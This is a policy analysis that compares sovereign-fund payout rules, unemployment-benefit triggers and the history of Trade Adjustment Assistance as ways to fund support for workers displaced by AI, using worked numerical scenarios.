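Suppose three funds support displaced workers, one under each formula. Each has been worth $1 trillion for years, and the workers need $50 billion a year. Then a market crash takes 25 percent off the funds in the same year that need doubles, and both stay at their new levels. Ignoring inflation, the payouts in billions of dollars, with the share of need they cover, are:

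| | Before | Next year | The year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of each fund | 1,000 | 750 | 750 |
| Workers' need | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Norway's formula | 30 (60%) | 22.5 (23%) | 22.5 (23%) |
| Alaska's formula | 50 (100%) | 50 (50%) | 47.5 (48%) |
| Yale's formula | 52.5 (105%) | 52.5 (53%) | 48.75 (49%) |

Norway's formula passes the whole loss on to the payout at once. Payouts under Alaska's and Yale's formulas are unchanged in the first year because both still use values from before the crash. In the second year, Yale's formula would give $49.9 billion, but the 6.5 percent ceiling lowers the payout slightly.

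Smoothing works as intended, since a university with salaries to pay can plan around a 5 or 7 percent cut much more easily than a 25 percent one. But none of these formulas includes the number of people out of work, so even the steadiest payout covers only about half of what workers need. Norway's allowance for recessions would help, though it does so by letting the government spend more than the formula provides.

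A market crash and a surge in need among displaced workers could easily come at the same time. Gilbert and Hrdlicka (2017) point out in *University endowments* that risky investments lose value in recessions, when a university's other sources of money also shrink. After the 2008 financial crisis, endowments cut their spending rates, and universities across the United States reduced student aid, froze hiring and stopped construction. Most job losses from past automation also came during recessions.

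A fund full of AI shares might instead rise sharply as AI replaced workers. If the three funds doubled to $2 trillion, Norway's formula would pay $60 billion the next year. Alaska's would still pay $50 billion, then $60 billion the year after. Yale's would pay $52.5 billion, then $80 billion because of its 4 percent floor. In this case, smoothing would delay money that workers could use, and none of the funds would cover the $100 billion need, although each would hold enough to meet it for twenty years.

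### The 5 percent in Sanders's bill

Senator Sanders's bill would pay out 5 percent of the fund's market value each year, and the bill's summary does not mention averaging that value over several years. Five percent is a conventional figure. The *2025 NACUBO-Commonfund Study of Endowments* reports that many endowments aim to earn inflation plus 5 percent so that they can spend about 5 percent. A fund that owned only AI companies could not count on that return.

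The payout on $7 trillion would be $350 billion. If all of it went to displaced workers, it would cover about 85 percent of the $413 billion that a peak year costs in the extreme scenario, and more than eight times the need in the substantial scenario. If the government instead divided it equally among about 340 million Americans, each would receive a little over $1,000. The 13.8 million extra unemployed people in the extreme scenario would then receive about $14 billion in total, roughly 3 percent of the cost of supporting them.

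The summary allows the money to go to direct payments or to other measures that raise living standards. The fund would need cash before it could spend on either, and AI companies' dividends would supply only a small part of it.

Munis (2026), in *Make AI work for ordinary people*, reports that Sanders was asked what would happen if AI companies kept making no profit. He answered that Americans would lose nothing because they would be given the shares, not buy them. They would indeed pay nothing for the shares, but if the shares fell by 25 percent, the payout would fall to about $262 billion and the yearly check to about $770, which would hurt families who had come to rely on the money.

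### Norway in the pandemic

Norway's guideline applies to spending over time, so a government can exceed it in a bad year without breaking a law. In 2020, as the pandemic closed much of the economy, Norway spent close to 4 percent of the fund. Spending has since fallen back below 3 percent.

One extra percentage point provided a lot of money because Norway's fund is so large relative to its economy. The IMF (2025) puts the fund at about 490 percent of mainland GDP, which excludes offshore oil and gas, in 2024, so one percent of the fund is nearly 5 percent of mainland GDP. Sanders's fund would be worth less than a quarter of American GDP, so an extra percentage point would come to about $70 billion, or 0.2 percent of GDP. An American fund of that size could not get through a severe wave of job losses with only small, temporary breaches of its spending rule.

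The fund's size also causes problems in good years. In a single year it grew from about 400 to 490 percent of mainland GDP. This raised the spending allowed under the 3 percent guideline from 12 to nearly 15 percent of mainland GDP, although the country's needs had not changed. The IMF worries that spending is increasing and tends to rise when the economy is already strong, and thinks changing the 3 percent figure would solve only part of the problem.

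### Alaska's dividend against its budget

Alaska divides its fund into two accounts. The principal holds the state's mineral royalties, which the constitution allows the state to invest but not spend. The earnings reserve holds interest, dividends and profits from sales, which legislators can spend by a simple majority vote. The yearly payout can come only from the reserve.

Until fiscal 2018, nearly everything the state paid out of the fund went to residents as dividends, $24.4 billion in all. Since fiscal 2019, the 5 percent payout has had to cover both dividends and public services, and it now provides more than 66 percent of the state's general revenue. The law still contains an older, more generous dividend formula, which legislators no longer follow.

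That formula would have given each resident about $3,900 in 2026, according to *PFD cuts leave money on the table* (Keithley, 2026). Legislators paid $1,200 instead and used the difference, about $1.8 billion in total, for the budget. Keithley campaigns for larger dividends and cites an Alaskan economist who calls the cut "the most regressive tax ever proposed." A cut in a flat payment takes as many dollars from a poor family as from a rich one. But the full dividend would have used roughly $2.6 billion of the $4.0 billion payout, and the state would have had to raise money elsewhere or cut services.

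The Alaska Permanent Fund's reserve has come close to running out. According to Rietveld, it held 16.7 times the next year's payments in 2017 but only 2.9 times by 2023. The decline came partly from the new, larger payout and partly from inflation-proofing, the yearly transfer into the principal to keep up with prices. Legislators skipped this transfer in several years after 2015, then made large catch-up transfers that sharply reduced the reserve. Alaska Public Media's *Alaska Permanent Fund headed for fiscal crisis* (2024) reported that in July 2024 the reserve did not yet have enough to cover the payout in the state budget. A simulation that year gave a 20 percent chance that the reserve would run out at least once in ten years, according to Institutional Investor's *The Board of Alaska Permanent Wants Reforms*.

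Good markets have since refilled the reserve. The fund returned 12.4 percent in the year to June 2026, when the reserve held $10.6 billion in realized earnings on top of the $4.0 billion set aside for the fiscal 2027 payout, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *APFC Board Approves Audited FY26 Financials and Advances FY28 Budget Proposal* (2026). Legislators also skipped that year's inflation-proofing, which kept about $1.5 billion in the reserve at the principal's expense. At the end of July, the corporation's *Committed to Alaskans* showed $5.7 billion left after setting aside the following payout and inflation-proofing. That would cover about 1.4 more payouts, so the reserve is in better shape than in 2024 but still depends on returns over the next few years.

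### Lasting forever or spending itself out

A fund with an end date can pay far more each year. If it earns a real return of r and has to last n years, the level payout that uses it up is

payout = value × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

A $1 trillion fund earning a real return of 4 percent can pay $40 billion a year forever, or about $74 billion a year for twenty years, $123 billion for ten or $191 billion for six.

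Whether a fund preserves or spends its capital matters most for how large it must be. A perpetual fund that spends 4 percent a year needs about $1 trillion to pay for the $41 billion peak year of the substantial scenario. A fund that can use up its capital needs at most $122 billion for the whole six-year wave. In the extreme scenario, the figures are $10.3 trillion and $1.24 trillion. A perpetual fund therefore requires collecting about eight times as much, though the country would still own the money after the wave.

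The comparison changes if job losses are permanent. If 3 percent of the labor force, about 5 million people, never found work again, supporting them at $30,000 each would cost $153 billion a year. A perpetual fund would need $3.8 trillion to cover that, while a spend-down fund of $1.24 trillion would run out after about ten years.

Nobody will know at the start which kind of loss it is. A government could handle this by paying what workers need each year, up to a fixed share of what is left in the fund. Suppose workers need $100 billion a year from the fund that has fallen to $750 billion, and the fund earns a real 4 percent. Without a limit, it pays in full for eight years, pays $68 billion in the ninth and is then empty. With a limit of 20 percent of the remaining balance, it pays in full for four years, then $87 billion in the fifth and $73 billion in the sixth. It still pays about $42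 billion in the ninth, and it never runs out. People who lose their jobs late get less than those who lose them early, but they still get something, and legislators can see from the shrinking payments, several years ahead, that they need another source of money.

### Keeping the savings from being spent early

A large fund can attract outside claims, such as taxes, that its spending rule cannot prevent. In July 2025 Congress raised the tax on Yale's investment income from 1.4 to 8 percent, starting in July 2026, and the university expects to have significantly less money for financial aid and research.

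A constitutional rule is the strongest protection, but the wording matters. According to Keithley's *Protecting the Permanent Fund corpus*, Alaska's legislators drained two savings accounts other than the Permanent Fund, the Statutory Budget Reserve and the Constitutional Budget Reserve. The Constitutional Budget Reserve was also in the constitution, but legislators could spend from it with a three-quarters vote. The Permanent Fund's principal, which has survived, has no such exception.

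The drawback is that Alaska cannot spend the principal even in an emergency. In June 2026 the principal and its unrealized gains came to about $74 billion, four-fifths of the fund. If the reserve ran out, the state could have a budget crisis while still owning those assets. A transition fund with the same restriction could leave workers unpaid while still holding most of its money.

The fund's trustees want to merge its two accounts and have the constitution limit the yearly payout to the long-run real return. Keithley (2026), in *The fiscal amendment*, reports that Governor-elect Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins also wants to amend the constitution's rules for the fund. Keithley opposes merging the accounts without other changes because legislators could then spend the principal whenever earnings fell short. By his count, the fund's real return reached 5 percent in only 29 of 48 years. He would accept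 a single account if the constitution also gave residents a fixed share of the payout, possibly half, and set a realistic cap on state spending. One compromise would limit the payout to 5 percent or the fund's average recent earnings, whichever is lower. That would protect the capital but cut payments after bad market years, when a transition fund might need to raise them.

A constitutional amendment needs the approval of two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states, so a federal transition fund would almost certainly have to rely on an ordinary law.

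Independent boards are better at protecting investments than at controlling spending. Alaska's trustees have passed four resolutions since 2000 asking for a single account and still do not have one, because only legislators and voters can change the structure. Sanders's commission, with no more than four of its seven members from one party, would have to promote five goals, from worker welfare to financial solvency, which is enough to justify almost any decision. It could not change the payout, which the bill fixes at 5 percent. A board that could raise payments might respond to a jump in layoffs within weeks, but voters would have little control over its mistakes.

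A dividend protects a fund by giving every citizen a reason to defend it. The founders of Alaska's fund designed its dividend partly for that purpose, according to BIEN (2019), a network that promotes basic income. The principal is intact, but legislators have cut the dividend to less than a third of what the formula in the law would give. Schena notes that the dividend was more than $3,200 as recently as 2022.

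Dividends are also hard to redirect. If Sanders's fund were already sending $1,000 a year to everyone, Congress could pay displaced workers from it only by stopping checks to more than 300 million people in the middle of a wave of job loss. People who receive money from a fund may also press for larger payments now instead of defending the savings, as the Pacific dockworkers' 1966 vote to share out their reserve suggests.

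A transition fund could instead limit what its money is spent on but not how much is spent. The law could let payments to displaced workers rise with the number of people displaced and require a supermajority for any other use. The money would then be available in the year workers needed it most. Congress could still repeal the supermajority requirement by an ordinary majority, but it would have to do so openly.

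## Triggers that start and stop payments

If payments are to rise with the number of people displaced, officials need a rule, or trigger, for when to begin. A trigger has five parts: an indicator (the statistic officials watch), a threshold (the value it has to pass), a waiting time (how long it has to stay past the threshold), a response (what the government then does) and an off-switch (the condition that ends the response). Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii, for example, planned a bill that would start "an automatic, whole of government response" if unemployment exceeded 5.5 percent for two quarters, according to Axios' *Schatz plots AI jobs bills* (2026).

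### How existing triggers have worked

Since 1970, the US Extended Benefits program has added weeks of payments during high unemployment in a state for people who have used up their regular benefits. Acosta, Mueller and colleagues (2023) reconstructed its rules over five decades in *Macroeconomic Effects of UI Extensions at Short and Long Durations*. Every state must add 13 weeks when its insured unemployment rate averages at least 5 percent over 13 weeks and that average is at least 120 percent of its level in the same weeks of the previous two years. The insured unemployment rate is the number of people drawing regular benefits divided by the number of workers covered. States can opt into a second rule based on the ordinary unemployment rate, which adds 13 weeks at 6.5 percent and 20 weeks at 8 percent, again only if the rate is well above its level a year or two earlier.

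The program has usually started late. National unemployment did not cross 6.5 percent until October 2008, ten months into the recession (Chodorow-Reich, Ganong and Gruber, *Should We Have Automatic Triggers for Unemployment Benefit Duration*). Congress has filled the gap with emergency extensions, but those of 1991 and 2002 began after the recessions had ended (Chodorow-Reich and Coglianese, *Unemployment Insurance and Macroeconomic Stabilization*).

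Adoption has also been uneven, with only 11 states using the optional rule by 2007. Many more joined in 2009, when the federal government began paying the whole cost instead of half, but 12 states still had not in 2012, and ten of those had given Barack Obama a below-median share of the vote in 2008. The insured unemployment rate is a poor indicator because it falls when fewer jobless people qualify for benefits. Florida's unemployment rate rose from 3.4 to 4.3 percent over 2025, while the number of people who applied and qualified for benefits fell by 12.8 percent, according to the National Employment Law Project's *UI Benefits Have Not Kept Up With the Rise in Unemployment*.

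Rules for stopping payments have caused trouble too. The Department of Labor's *Trigger Notice No. 2020* (2020) shows that extra weeks of benefits ended in Arizona on December 12, 2020, when unemployment there was 7.4 percent. Alaska kept them with unemployment at 7.0 percent. Arizona's insured unemployment rate had dropped to 4.2 percent, while Alaska's was 6.6 percent.

The requirement that unemployment be rising would do more harm if job losses lasted. Suppose a state's unemployment rate jumps from 5 to 10 percent and stays there. After two years, the rate will have been 10 percent in both comparison years, so it no longer counts as rising and the extra weeks of benefits stop.

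The Sahm rule is meant to be faster. It signals a recession when the three-month average of national unemployment is at least 0.5 points above its lowest level in the previous 12 months. Chodorow-Reich, Ganong and Gruber tested it as a trigger for benefits. When the national rule was met, state unemployment was at least one point higher six months later in about half of cases, and it was never lower. State versions often gave false alarms, partly because early state figures are unreliable. Even plans that used the national rule would have paid out in stronger job markets, on average, than plans without it, because the rule can start payments while unemployment is still very low. The national rule was met in July 2024, but no recession followed.

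Slow job losses from AI could fail to trigger the Sahm rule. In Korinek and colleagues' substantial scenario, unemployment rises by 0.8 percentage points over three and a half years, so it probably never meets the rule's threshold of a half-point rise within 12 months.

In this comparison, Congress's emergency extensions covered about as many people as the automatic plans would have, at similar cost, and paid out in weaker job markets on average. But workers could not plan around emergency benefits, because they lapsed seven times between 2002 and 2012, and the maximum fell from 67 extra weeks to none in January 2014.

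Senator Ron Wyden's *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act* (2025) would fix several of these faults. It would drop the requirement that unemployment be rising, have the federal government pay the full cost, and let people already receiving extra weeks of benefits keep receiving them for up to six months after the program switches off.

### Proposals for AI

Anthropic's June 2026 framework uses unemployment as its main indicator because it is familiar and regularly measured. It sets out three tiers:

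- At about 5 percent, it recommends the investment accounts described earlier, wage insurance, training grants, easier occupational licensing and tax credits for firms that move staff into new roles.
- At about 10 percent, it would lengthen unemployment benefits under one rule for all states and support workers in the hardest-hit industries. Monthly payments would go to people who have used up their benefits and to new job seekers who cannot find work. Anthropic would also support rules that slow the pace at which firms displace workers, provided they bind every firm.
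- Above the historical peak, benefits would last longer and move toward one flat amount for everyone. Anthropic lists a basic income, wealth funds and new taxes as candidates for this stage but does not yet endorse any of them.

The framework specifies no waiting time, no rule for stopping payments, and no particular historical peak. Unemployment reached 10.8 percent in late 1982, 14.8 percent for one month in 2020, and roughly 25 percent in 1933. The 11.9 percent in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario would therefore fall in the top tier if the 1982 peak is used, and in the middle tier if either of the others is.

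Alex Bores, a New York legislator, proposed an "AI dividend" in April 2026 while running for Congress. In *AI Is Moving Fast*, he names three triggers: a sustained fall in labor force participation, wage compression in affected industries, and rapid AI-driven productivity growth without matching job growth. Any one would start direct payments to Americans and spending on training and AI oversight. He gives no thresholds. Part of the money would come from warrants, which are rights to buy AI companies' shares at a fixed price well above today's. For a share that trades at $100 now, a warrant to buy at $200 pays nothing if the price stays below $200, but $300 if it reaches $500.

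Michael Mills proposes a single index instead. In *A Plan for Economic Security in an AI Future* (2025), Mills adds up unemployment, underemployment and lost pay:

index = (100 − E) + (U6 − U3) + 2 × (inflation − wage growth) × E/100

Here E is the percentage of people aged 25 to 54 who have a job. U3 is the official unemployment rate, and U6 also counts people who want a job but have recently stopped looking, as well as part-timers who want full-time work. Mills sets the index's normal level at 22 and estimates that it peaked at 35 after the 2008 financial crisis.

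If the index stayed above 37 for six months, all companies, not only AI developers, would owe a quarterly tax of 0.01 percent of their value for each point above 22, payable in shares or cash. At 37 points the tax would be 0.15 percent, or $90 billion a quarter if American companies are worth $60 trillion.

| | Indicator | Starts | Waiting time | Stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extended Benefits | Insured or ordinary unemployment, by state | 5% insured or, where adopted, 6.5% ordinary, and rising | About three months, by averaging | When no rule is met, after at least 13 weeks |
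| Wyden's bill | Ordinary unemployment, state or national | 5.5%, with more weeks at 6.5%, 7.5% and 8.5% | Three months, by averaging | Below 5.5%, with up to six months' grace |
| Anthropic | National unemployment | About 5%, about 10%, above the record | Not given | Not given |
| Bores | Participation, pay, or productivity without jobs | Not given | "Sustained" for participation | Not given |
| Mills | Job disruption index | Above 37 | Six months | Below about 33 |

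### A 10 percent trigger in four hard cases

*Workers who stop looking.* Suppose 7 million people in a labor force of 170 million are unemployed, and AI displaces another 17 million. If they all look for work, unemployment is 14 percent. If 10 million of them stop looking, they no longer count as unemployed or as part of the labor force. The official rate is then 14 million out of 160 million, or under 9 percent, and a trigger set at 10 percent doesn't start payments.

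Labor force participation would catch this, but it also falls as the population ages, so Bores's trigger would need a carefully set threshold. The share of 25- to 54-year-olds with a job, which Mills uses, mostly avoids that problem, but it leaves out people in their early twenties, whom reduced hiring affects most.

If unemployment in a metropolitan area with 200,000 workers rises from 4 to 20 percent, 32,000 more people are out of work. That adds about 0.02 percentage points to the national unemployment rate and less than one point to the rate of a state with 4 million workers.

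Only a local indicator would catch job losses concentrated in one area. Massachusetts uses one. It raises its maximum from 26 to 30 weeks of benefits when annual unemployment in any of its metropolitan areas exceeds 5.1 percent, which has been the case since April 2025, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *How Many Weeks of Unemployment Compensation Are Available?*. The extra weeks go to the whole state, even to places that are doing well. Paying only the affected area would cost less, but survey estimates for small areas are even less reliable than those for states. Employers' payroll tax records count nearly every job in a county and would be a better local measure, although they take about half a year to appear.

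An ordinary recession can set off a trigger set at 10 percent unemployment. U.S. unemployment has reached that level in three periods since the Second World War, beginning in 1982, 2009 and 2020, and AI caused none of them. In 2009 it reached 10.0 percent only in October, so a trigger that used a three-month average would have missed that recession.

Output could help distinguish an AI wave from a recession, since a recession lowers output and AI should raise it. A rule could require both high unemployment and record output. This rule would have given a false alarm in 2011, when American output had passed its earlier peak and unemployment was about 9 percent. It would also hold back payments if firms automated during a downturn, as they often have. Bores's productivity trigger has a similar weakness, because productivity grew quickly in 2009 while employers were cutting millions of jobs.

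In the extreme scenario, immediate pay cuts would keep unemployment low, so an unemployment trigger would not start payments even though cognitive workers would be earning 42 percent less than without AI.

Mills's index would probably trigger payments if most workers lost 42 percent of their pay over three and a half years. That loss averages about 14 percent a year, and with employment and underemployment at normal levels, the index passes 37 when typical pay falls almost 9 percent behind prices in a year. But the index uses median pay, which would barely move if pay collapsed for one worker in five. Bores's test of wages in affected industries would work better in that case, provided someone had decided in advance which industries counted.

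### False alarms, misses and phased payments

A fund with a low unemployment threshold pays out in ordinary recessions, while one with a high threshold starts paying after many families have spent their savings. Suppose 170 million people are in the labor force, 4 percent unemployment is normal, and full support costs $30,000 a year for each unemployed person above that level. In an ordinary recession, unemployment rises steadily to 7 percent over 18 months and falls back over the next 18. In an AI wave, it rises steadily to 12 percent over three years. The table compares two all-or-nothing triggers with one that pays a quarter of full support at 5.5 percent unemployment, half at 6.5, three-quarters at 7.5 and all of it at 8.5, the same thresholds as in Wyden's bill.

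| Trigger | Spending in the recession | AI wave: first payment | AI wave: full payment | Spending in the wave's first three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything at 5.5% | $172 billion | Month 7 | Month 7 | $590 billion |
| Everything at 10% | 0 | Month 27 | Month 27 | $268 billion |
| Phased | $61 billion | Month 7 | Month 20 | $514 billion |

Averaging and publication delays would add about two months to each start date. A worker who loses a job in the first month of the wave and gets 26 weeks of regular benefits would exhaust them in month 7, then wait another 20 months for payments under a 10 percent trigger. In Florida, where benefits last 12 weeks, the wait would be almost two years.

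The low trigger would be much better for these workers, but a single recession could empty a $122 billion fund, enough to cover the substantial scenario, before the recession ended. Phased payments would use half of that money in the recession, yet still spend 87 percent as much as the low trigger in the first three years of the AI wave. Their weakness is that workers would get only a quarter of full support in the early months, about $500 a month in cash. That is easier to defend if regular unemployment insurance is paying most people during those months, but at present it does not, and only 28 percent of the unemployed received it in 2018.

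Mills's plan has an extremely high threshold. If unemployment reached 11.9 percent and underemployment doubled, his index would be about 32 before counting any fall in pay. The tax would start only if typical pay were also falling about 3 percent a year after inflation, and only after a six-month wait. Mills wants the threshold to be this high, comparing the plan to an airplane's life vests, and a tax that almost never applies may be easier to pass. But the fund would be empty when the crisis officially began, so the government would have to borrow to make the first payments.

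The type of aid a trigger releases also matters. Extra weeks of benefits help only people who have been out of work for a long time, and Chodorow-Reich and Coglianese estimate that even at the peak of a severe recession, two-thirds of the unemployed have been out of work for less than 26 weeks. A fund that only lengthened benefits would therefore do little early in a fast wave of job loss. Larger weekly payments, or payments to people who never qualified for benefits, would reach more of the unemployed at that stage.

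Phasing should also apply when triggers turn off. The gap between Mills's thresholds of 37 and 33 keeps the tax from switching on and off every few months. Without a grace period, individuals face what Chodorow-Reich and colleagues call a "hard landing", in which someone six weeks into a 26-week extension loses the remaining 20 weeks when the state's unemployment rate dips.

Generous payments can also slightly delay the trigger that stops them, because they raise the unemployment rate it depends on. Acosta and colleagues found that 13 extra weeks of benefits raised unemployment by about 0.28 percentage points where benefits would otherwise have lasted less than 60 weeks, and by almost nothing where they already lasted longer. Anthropic cites research showing that extensions did little to discourage job search in the 2007–09 recession and the pandemic. Acosta and colleagues' results are consistent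 with this for the recession, when benefits lasted very long, but their estimates of the effect where benefits were shorter are larger when pandemic data are included.

### Must AI be the cause?

A clerk displaced by AI and a cook whose restaurant closed in a recession need income equally, so a trigger for payments can ignore why people lost their jobs. The fund will then sometimes pay out in ordinary recessions, and its designers can allow for that in its size. The cause matters more for taxes, since AI companies could fairly object if a banking crisis raised their rates under Representative Casar's bill. A tax trigger could require some evidence of AI's role in the job losses, while payments depended on unemployment alone. Trade programs have instead established the cause for each group of workers, which is harder.

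Evidence about why jobs are lost is thin, even nationally. The Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee (2026) reports that employers cited AI in 54,694 of the more than 1.1 million job cuts announced in 2025. That is about 4,600 a month, compared with the roughly 1,200 Goldman counted for October 2026. If the two counts are comparable, a trigger based on them would have moved further from its threshold while AI use was growing.

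The bipartisan *AI Workforce PREPARE Act* would improve the data without starting any payments. It would set up an AI research hub in the Labor Department, track how workers move between jobs in at least 15 occupations, and publish employment forecasts with ranges that reflect the uncertainty about AI. Employers would have to report when AI "was a substantial factor" in a mass layoff, according to Nextgov's *AI's impact on US workforce receives renewed legislative scrutiny* (2025). The Senate held a hearing on the bill in July 2026.

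The PREPARE Act's layoff reports would miss firms that cut jobs by leaving vacancies unfilled. A separate bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner would also make companies report positions they left unfilled because of automation, according to FedScoop. The research hub's mandate would end four years after the PREPARE Act became law. If Congress passed it in 2027, the hub could close in 2031, possibly in the middle of a wave of job losses.

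### Who controls the numbers

When payments depend on a statistic, people have reasons to influence it. An employer that expects to be taxed for reporting AI layoffs will blame the economy instead. A state that makes unemployment benefits harder to claim lowers its insured unemployment rate, which can keep Extended Benefits from starting, even if the state didn't intend that.

National figures are harder to manipulate, but President Trump fired the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics in August 2025 after a weak jobs report. Mills acknowledges that the bureau's data may become politicized and suggests checking the index against other public and private sources. Good-faith revisions also cause disputes, so the law should specify whether the trigger uses the first published figure or the revised one.

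A phased trigger also leaves less to gain from a small change in the data. In the example above, a reported rate of 10.0 percent instead of 9.9 percent would release about $306 billion a year under the all-or-nothing rule. The largest step in the phased version is about $57 billion, at 8.5 percent. A formula that raised payments slightly for every tenth of a point would have no large steps.

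## Trade adjustment programs and the benefits they pay

A trigger can start payments in the right month without settling who should get them. The United States spent sixty years deciding that one workplace at a time through Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), a federal program for people who lose their jobs to foreign competition. Academics, members of Congress and AI companies now cite TAA as a model, but Leibenluft (2026) argues in *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* that few of them consider what worked and what didn't.

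### From petition to payment

Suppose a furniture factory lays off 200 people after its biggest customer switches to imported chairs. Under the rules in force until 2022, described in the Congressional Research Service's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers* (2023), the workers, their union, the firm or a state agency could petition the Department of Labor. Investigators would then examine the factory's sales and ask its customers what they now bought instead, to decide whether foreign competition had "contributed importantly" to the layoffs. If the department certified the group, each worker still had to claim benefits from a state agency.

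Most of the money was tied to training. Workers who had used up their unemployment insurance and enrolled in an approved course received a weekly payment equal to their last unemployment check. Unemployment insurance and this payment could together last 130 weeks, though the last 13 were only for people who needed them to finish a course. The program also paid for the course, helped with job searches and sometimes covered the cost of moving. A tax credit, which expired at the start of 2022, covered 72.5 percent of health insurance premiums. Workers aged 50 and over who took a lower-paid job could receive wage insurance instead of the weekly payment.

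Participants used some of these benefits far more than others. In fiscal 2021, 95 percent received job-search help or case management and 51 percent received training, but only 11 percent collected wage insurance. Fewer than 1 percent received money for a job search or a move.

The Century Foundation, a progressive think tank, put the average cost of training at $13,623 per participant, compared with $2,861 in the general federal program for displaced workers. Congress capped spending on training and related services at $450 million a year, then capped training alone at $220 million for the program's final year. At $13,623 each, $450 million would train about 33,000 people if none of it went to administration. If AI displaced 1.5 million workers a year, roughly Goldman's pace, and half of them wanted the same training, training them would cost about $10 billion a year, nearly 23 times the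 $450 million cap.

In the Trade Act of 1974, Congress created a trust fund for trade adjustment assistance that was meant to grow as imports rose, but no administration ever put it into operation. Leibenluft thinks a similar fund, financed by taxes on those who profit most from AI, could help workers the technology displaces.

### Eligibility since 1962

President Kennedy promoted the program as part of a deal to lower tariffs. The 1962 law required workers to show that trade agreements had increased imports and that those imports were the major cause of their job loss. For more than six years, officials approved none of the 26 applications they received.

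Congress loosened the eligibility test in 1974 and gave officials 60 days to decide each case. They certified 1.3 million workers between 1975 and 1981, more than half of them in 1980 alone. The Reagan administration then became stricter, and the approval rate fell from 81 percent in 1980 to below 15 percent in the next two years. Congress also cut the payments. Applications fell so far that one expert suspected many workers thought the program had ended.

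Later Congresses widened it again. Workers whose plants moved to Mexico or Canada became eligible in the 1990s, workers who made components in 2002, and service workers in 2009. In fiscal 2010, after the financial crisis, officials certified about 280,000 people. Under a 2015 law, the rules tightened automatically in July 2021, shutting out service workers, who include most office staff exposed to AI, and many people whose jobs had moved abroad.

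New certifications stopped on July 1, 2022, because Congress did not renew Trade Adjustment Assistance. The Department of Labor (2022) said the lapse would affect nearly 100,000 workers a year. The lapse also cut off workers in already certified groups who were laid off after June 30. By December 2024, 995 petitions covering 150,058 workers were pending, and the law barred officials from investigating any of them, according to *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers (TAA) Program Impacts of Program Termination* (2024).

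The Department of Labor shut down its online petition system in May 2025, and only workers certified and laid off before the deadline can still receive benefits. The Trump administration has proposed closing the program altogether. A sister program for firms is also ending, and its last grants are due to close by September 2028, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The *TAA Modernization Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from March, would instead undo the 2015 law's expiry rules and let a single worker file a petition for a group.

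Congress passed most of the expansions as part of trade bills, because lawmakers used the program to win votes for freer trade. When Congress stopped passing trade bills, lawmakers had no bill to attach even technical fixes to. An AI fund created to win votes for another AI law could likewise go without fixes once that law had passed.

### Did it help the people it reached?

*Estimated Impacts for Participants in the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program* (Schochet, D'Amico and colleagues, 2012), written for the Department of Labor, is the best-known evaluation of the program. It compared participants with similar people who had claimed only unemployment insurance. Over four years, participants had lower total income, even counting the program's payments, because they spent so long in training. By the end of that period they had almost caught up in employment and earnings, and were slightly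 ahead by some measures. *The Benefits and Costs of the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program* (Dolfin and Schochet, 2012) used these results to estimate a net loss to society of $53,802 per participant.

Matched comparisons can't account for differences that are missing from the records used for matching. Two laid-off machinists can have the same age, pay and work history, but only one has a brother-in-law who is hiring. That machinist takes the job while the other enrolls in a course, and the course then looks like the reason for their different outcomes. The program's design made this problem worse. Income support began only after unemployment insurance ran out, so many recipients had already spent months failing to find work.

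Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, estimated the effect of approval by using differences between the investigators who judged the petitions. Some approved far more cases than others in the same industry, and which investigator handled a petition was nearly random. Suppose one investigator approves 80 percent of petitions and another 60 percent, and the workers whose cases went to the more lenient one later earn $4,000 more on average. The two groups should otherwise be alike, so the extra approvals must account for the gap, which means approval raises a worker's later earnings by about $20,000 (4,000 / 0.2).

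Using 20 years of Census Bureau data, Hyman found that workers who retrained gave up roughly $10,000 in income while studying but earned about $50,000 more over ten years. They were also more likely to change industry and to move to places with better jobs. The yearly gains shrank over time only in states where training was short. Hyman estimates that the program more than paid back its cost to society.

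The studies probably conflict partly because four years is too short a time to judge a training program, but the Great Recession seems more important. Participants in the 2012 evaluation were finishing their courses in the worst job market for decades, whereas Hyman's data cover good years and bad. The short follow-up is the usual explanation, but the gains Hyman found were largest early on, when Schochet and colleagues should have seen them.

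The two comparisons also cover different workers. Hyman's method measures the effect on workers in borderline cases, where another investigator might have decided differently. Workers from a town that had clearly lost its main industry to imports might have gained less, because there were fewer jobs nearby to train for.

Hyman's comparison is the more convincing evidence that retraining can raise earnings. But conditions in a severe AI wave would be closer to those of the 2012 evaluation, with many people finishing courses at once and few employers hiring. Solon and Gramm, writing for the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, conclude from past programs that such help does little for workers and costs society more. Their conclusion fits the older evaluations well, but not Hyman's findings.

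### Most people hurt by imports got no help

David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson estimated that competition from China eliminated as many as 2 million American jobs in the early to mid-2000s. Between 2004 and 2006, Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) covered about 130,000 workers a year affected by imports from any country, and fewer than 50,000 a year entered training. Even if every worker certified in those three years had lost a job to Chinese imports, they would account for less than a fifth of the 2 million.

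In the areas hit hardest by Chinese imports, most of the added government support came from programs other than Trade Adjustment Assistance. In *The China Syndrome* (2013), Autor, Dorn and Hanson calculated that for each extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker, government payments to an area's residents rose by about $58 per person. Trade Adjustment Assistance accounted for about 23 cents of that increase, while disability insurance, which people generally receive only if they can no longer work, accounted for about $8.

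Communities received even less help. A program set up after the North American Free Trade Agreement offered loans and grants to counties that had lost jobs. It took more than three years to start paying out and received less than $45 million in total.

Officials had worried much more about paying ineligible workers than about missing eligible ones. Workers who qualified often waited months or years after their layoff for their first benefits. Unions called the program "burial insurance." They were also among the main filers of petitions, so workers in workplaces without a union were less likely to have anyone to file for them.

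Yotam Margalit found that job losses from foreign competition reduced the governing party's vote in the 2004 election more than other job losses did, and that the effect was larger where officials had turned down more applicants for adjustment assistance. Sung Eun Kim and Krzysztof Pelc found that counties where more petitions succeeded later asked for fewer tariffs, while rejected petitions made no difference. A transition fund that promised help and then refused most claims could increase opposition to AI.

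### Wage insurance

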